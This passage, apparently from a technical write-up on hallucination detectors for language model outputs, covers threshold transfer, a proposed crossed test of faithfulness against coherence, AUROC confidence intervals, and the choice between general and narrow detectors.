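| Task | Threshold | Hallucinated outputs caught | Sound outputs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5, chosen on questions | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Summaries | 0.5, kept | 95% | 70% | 62.5% |
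| Summaries | 0.8, chosen on summaries | 75% | 30% | 72.5% |

This detector loses 17.5 points when it is moved to summaries. A new threshold recovers 10 of them, and the other 7.5 are lost because the detector is worse at separating good summaries from bad ones. An operator can reset the threshold with some labelled summaries, but recovering the rest requires a better detector.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are hallucinated. With the old threshold, the detector flags 95 of these and 630 sound summaries, so 13% of its flags are correct. With the new one, it flags 75 hallucinated summaries and 270 sound ones, so 22% are correct. Both rates are low, but the new threshold leaves a person less than half as many summaries to check.

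The new threshold has to be set on labelled examples outside the test set, or its accuracy will look too high. Repeating the exercise with 25, 50 and 100 labelled summaries would also be useful. If 50 are enough to recover most of the 10 points, a detector whose threshold doesn't transfer may still be a practical choice.

### A crossed test for faithfulness and coherence

Targeted changes to texts, like those of Hu and colleagues, can show whether a detector measures faithfulness, coherence or quality in general. A crossed test would go further by making two kinds of change both separately and together. It would start with summaries that people have judged faithful and coherent, and use four versions of each:

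- the original;
- a version with one fact changed, such as a walk of ten hours in place of two and a half;
- a version with its sentences shuffled;
- a version with both changes.

Here are the average scores one might expect, with higher scores for better summaries. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Version | Faithfulness detector | Coherence scorer | General quality score |
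|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fact changed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Shuffled | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The effect of changing a fact is the average of the second and fourth rows minus the average of the first and third. For the faithfulness detector, this is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The effect of shuffling is the average of the last two rows minus the average of the first two, which is 0 for the faithfulness detector. For the coherence scorer, changing a fact has an effect of 0 and shuffling has an effect of −0.5. For the general quality score, the effect is −0.3 for both. On a test that contained only originals and summaries with changed facts, the general quality score would look like a slightly weak faithfulness detector.

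The fourth version also shows whether one fault hides the other. A detector might detect the ten-hour walk in an orderly summary but miss it in a shuffled one. The false fact would then lower the summary's score much less in the shuffled version.

Some results are predictable. Neither SummaC nor semantic entropy could work as a coherence scorer in this test, because shuffling can't affect SummaC's score, and semantic entropy, which doesn't use the edited text, gives all four versions the same score.

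Shuffling can also change the facts. Take this summary:

> Valentina Tereshkova flew in space in 1963. Sally Ride followed in 1983. She later taught physics.

Swapping the first two sentences makes "she" seem to mean Tereshkova. The summary then makes a false claim about her, so a faithfulness detector is right to lower the summary's score. Phrases such as "the next day" cause the same problem. One solution is to replace pronouns and relative dates with names and exact dates in all four versions before shuffling, although this makes the originals slightly clumsy. People should still check that every shuffled summary is faithful and discard those that aren't.

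A complete shuffle may be too easy to detect. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), a language model distinguished original newspaper articles from shuffled ones with 97.8% accuracy. The paper proposes a harder version that reorders blocks of neighbouring sentences but keeps each block intact. *BBScore* (2023) also shuffles blocks, as well as sentences within small windows of the text, to produce different degrees of incoherence. Summaries in the crossed test would need at least four or five sentences to be shuffled in these ways, which rules out XSum.

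Even a hard shuffle tests only one part of coherence, sentence order. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) treats sentence order as a broad baseline for comparison with tests of more specific faults. A summary can be in the right order and still repeat itself or drift off the subject, so passing the crossed test shows only that a score responds to order.

The edits must not reveal which versions contain a false fact, as a language model's style might. Changing a single name or number by hand is safer. The versions without a false fact should get a harmless edit of the same size, such as a synonym, so that a detector can't succeed by picking up signs of editing.

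### How many examples a test needs

Many of the differences in this field are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUROC, A, from a test with h hallucinated outputs and s sound ones:

SE = √[ (A(1 − A) + (h − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (h × s) ]

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random hallucinated outputs both score higher than a random sound one. Q₂ approximates the chance that a random hallucinated output scores higher than two random sound ones. With an AUROC of 0.60 and 100 outputs of each kind, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.450, so:

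SE = √[ (0.24 + 99 × 0.069 + 99 × 0.090) / 10,000 ] = 0.040

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about ±0.08, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68. That covers most of the range between a nearly useless detector and the best ones on XSum.

| Hallucinated | Sound | 95% interval at an AUROC of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | 100 | ±0.08 |
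| 250 | 250 | ±0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.02 |

The first two rows have the same total, but the first is much less precise because hallucinations are rare. Collecting more outputs without hallucinations would help only a little.

The formula agrees well with resampling, which takes more work. Faujdar and Kadvani resampled their 2,000 test items 2,000 times and recalculated the AUROC each time. For the entailment model's 0.567 on summaries, this gave an interval of ±0.025, the same as the formula gives. For ReDeEP's 0.58 on the 150 RAGTruth summaries by LLaMA-2 7B, of which 51 were hallucinated, the formula gives about ±0.10, so that result is compatible with guessing.

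When two detectors score the same outputs, comparing their separate intervals is too cautious, because an unusually hard set of outputs tends to lower both scores. A better method is to resample the outputs and calculate the difference between the two scores each time. On HaluEval's dialogues, the interval for Faujdar and Kadvani's ensemble (0.729–0.770) slightly overlaps the one for their entailment model (0.692–0.735). But the interval for the difference, 0.015 to 0.057, excludes zero, so the ensemble is probably better. On summaries, the interval for the difference was −0.009 to 0.022, so either detector could be better.

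These intervals assume independent outputs. If a test has 16 summaries of each article, as SummEval does, or four versions of each summary, as the crossed test would, researchers should resample whole articles. The intervals also leave out other variation, such as randomness in training a detector.

### One general detector or several narrow ones

The practical case for a general detector is strong, because narrow detectors each need their own labelled examples and maintenance, and every output has to be sent to the right one. Training on many tasks can also produce a good detector. On HaluEval's summaries, the yes-or-no version of Xu and colleagues' HAD beat GPT-4o by 13 points and Lynx, a detector built for retrieval-augmented generation, by 16. However, its weak result on FaithBench is a reason for caution.

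The results in *OpenHalDet* offer some support for a general *recipe*. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA came within 0.03 of the best AUROC on six of the eight kinds of task that the benchmark covers. But a team following the recipe would still need labels for every task.

Dubanowska and colleagues base their case for narrow detectors on a comparison with work on defending image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs. Researchers in that field had similar trouble finding a method that worked for every case, and were advised to restrict the problem.

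*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from individual neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. Detectors based on these neurons transferred poorly between subject areas, sometimes doing worse than chance, though they transferred partially between law and science. The paper concludes that each new area needs its own labels and a retrained classifier. Its evidence covers one kind of white-box detector and changes of subject, so it applies less to a detector that compares summaries with their sources.

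A more basic objection is that a single score cannot measure both faithfulness and truth, however the detector is trained. The Moon summary that names Armstrong is unfaithful but true, so a faithfulness detector should flag it and a detector of false claims should pass it. A general model can avoid this problem by scoring each property separately, as UniEval does, or by naming the type of error, as HAD does.

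Using one judge model with different criteria for each task is a compromise. The operator maintains a single model and changes only the prompt, asking it to check summaries for faithfulness and trivia answers for false claims. GPT-5.4's labels on trivia came much closer to human labels when Valjakka et al. gave it the right definition. He et al. also recommend defining the quality being rated in the prompt, because doing so changed GPT-3.5's ratings of coherence and faithfulness.

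A judge model's rating of one quality can influence its rating of another, and small judges may not follow the criteria at all. Calling a large judge for every output also costs far more than running a probe.

Testing such a judge requires labels from another source. If GPT-4o-mini both labels a benchmark and is tested on it, any labelling mistake it repeats as a detector will be scored as correct.

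The better choice between general and narrow detectors may well differ by task, and the table of training and test tasks can help operators make it. For each task, researchers could compare the general detector with narrow ones trained on 100, 500 and 2,000 labelled examples. If a narrow detector needs 2,000 labelled summaries to match the general one, most operators would be better off with the general one. A narrow detector is more practical if it needs only 100, which would probably take a day or two to label.
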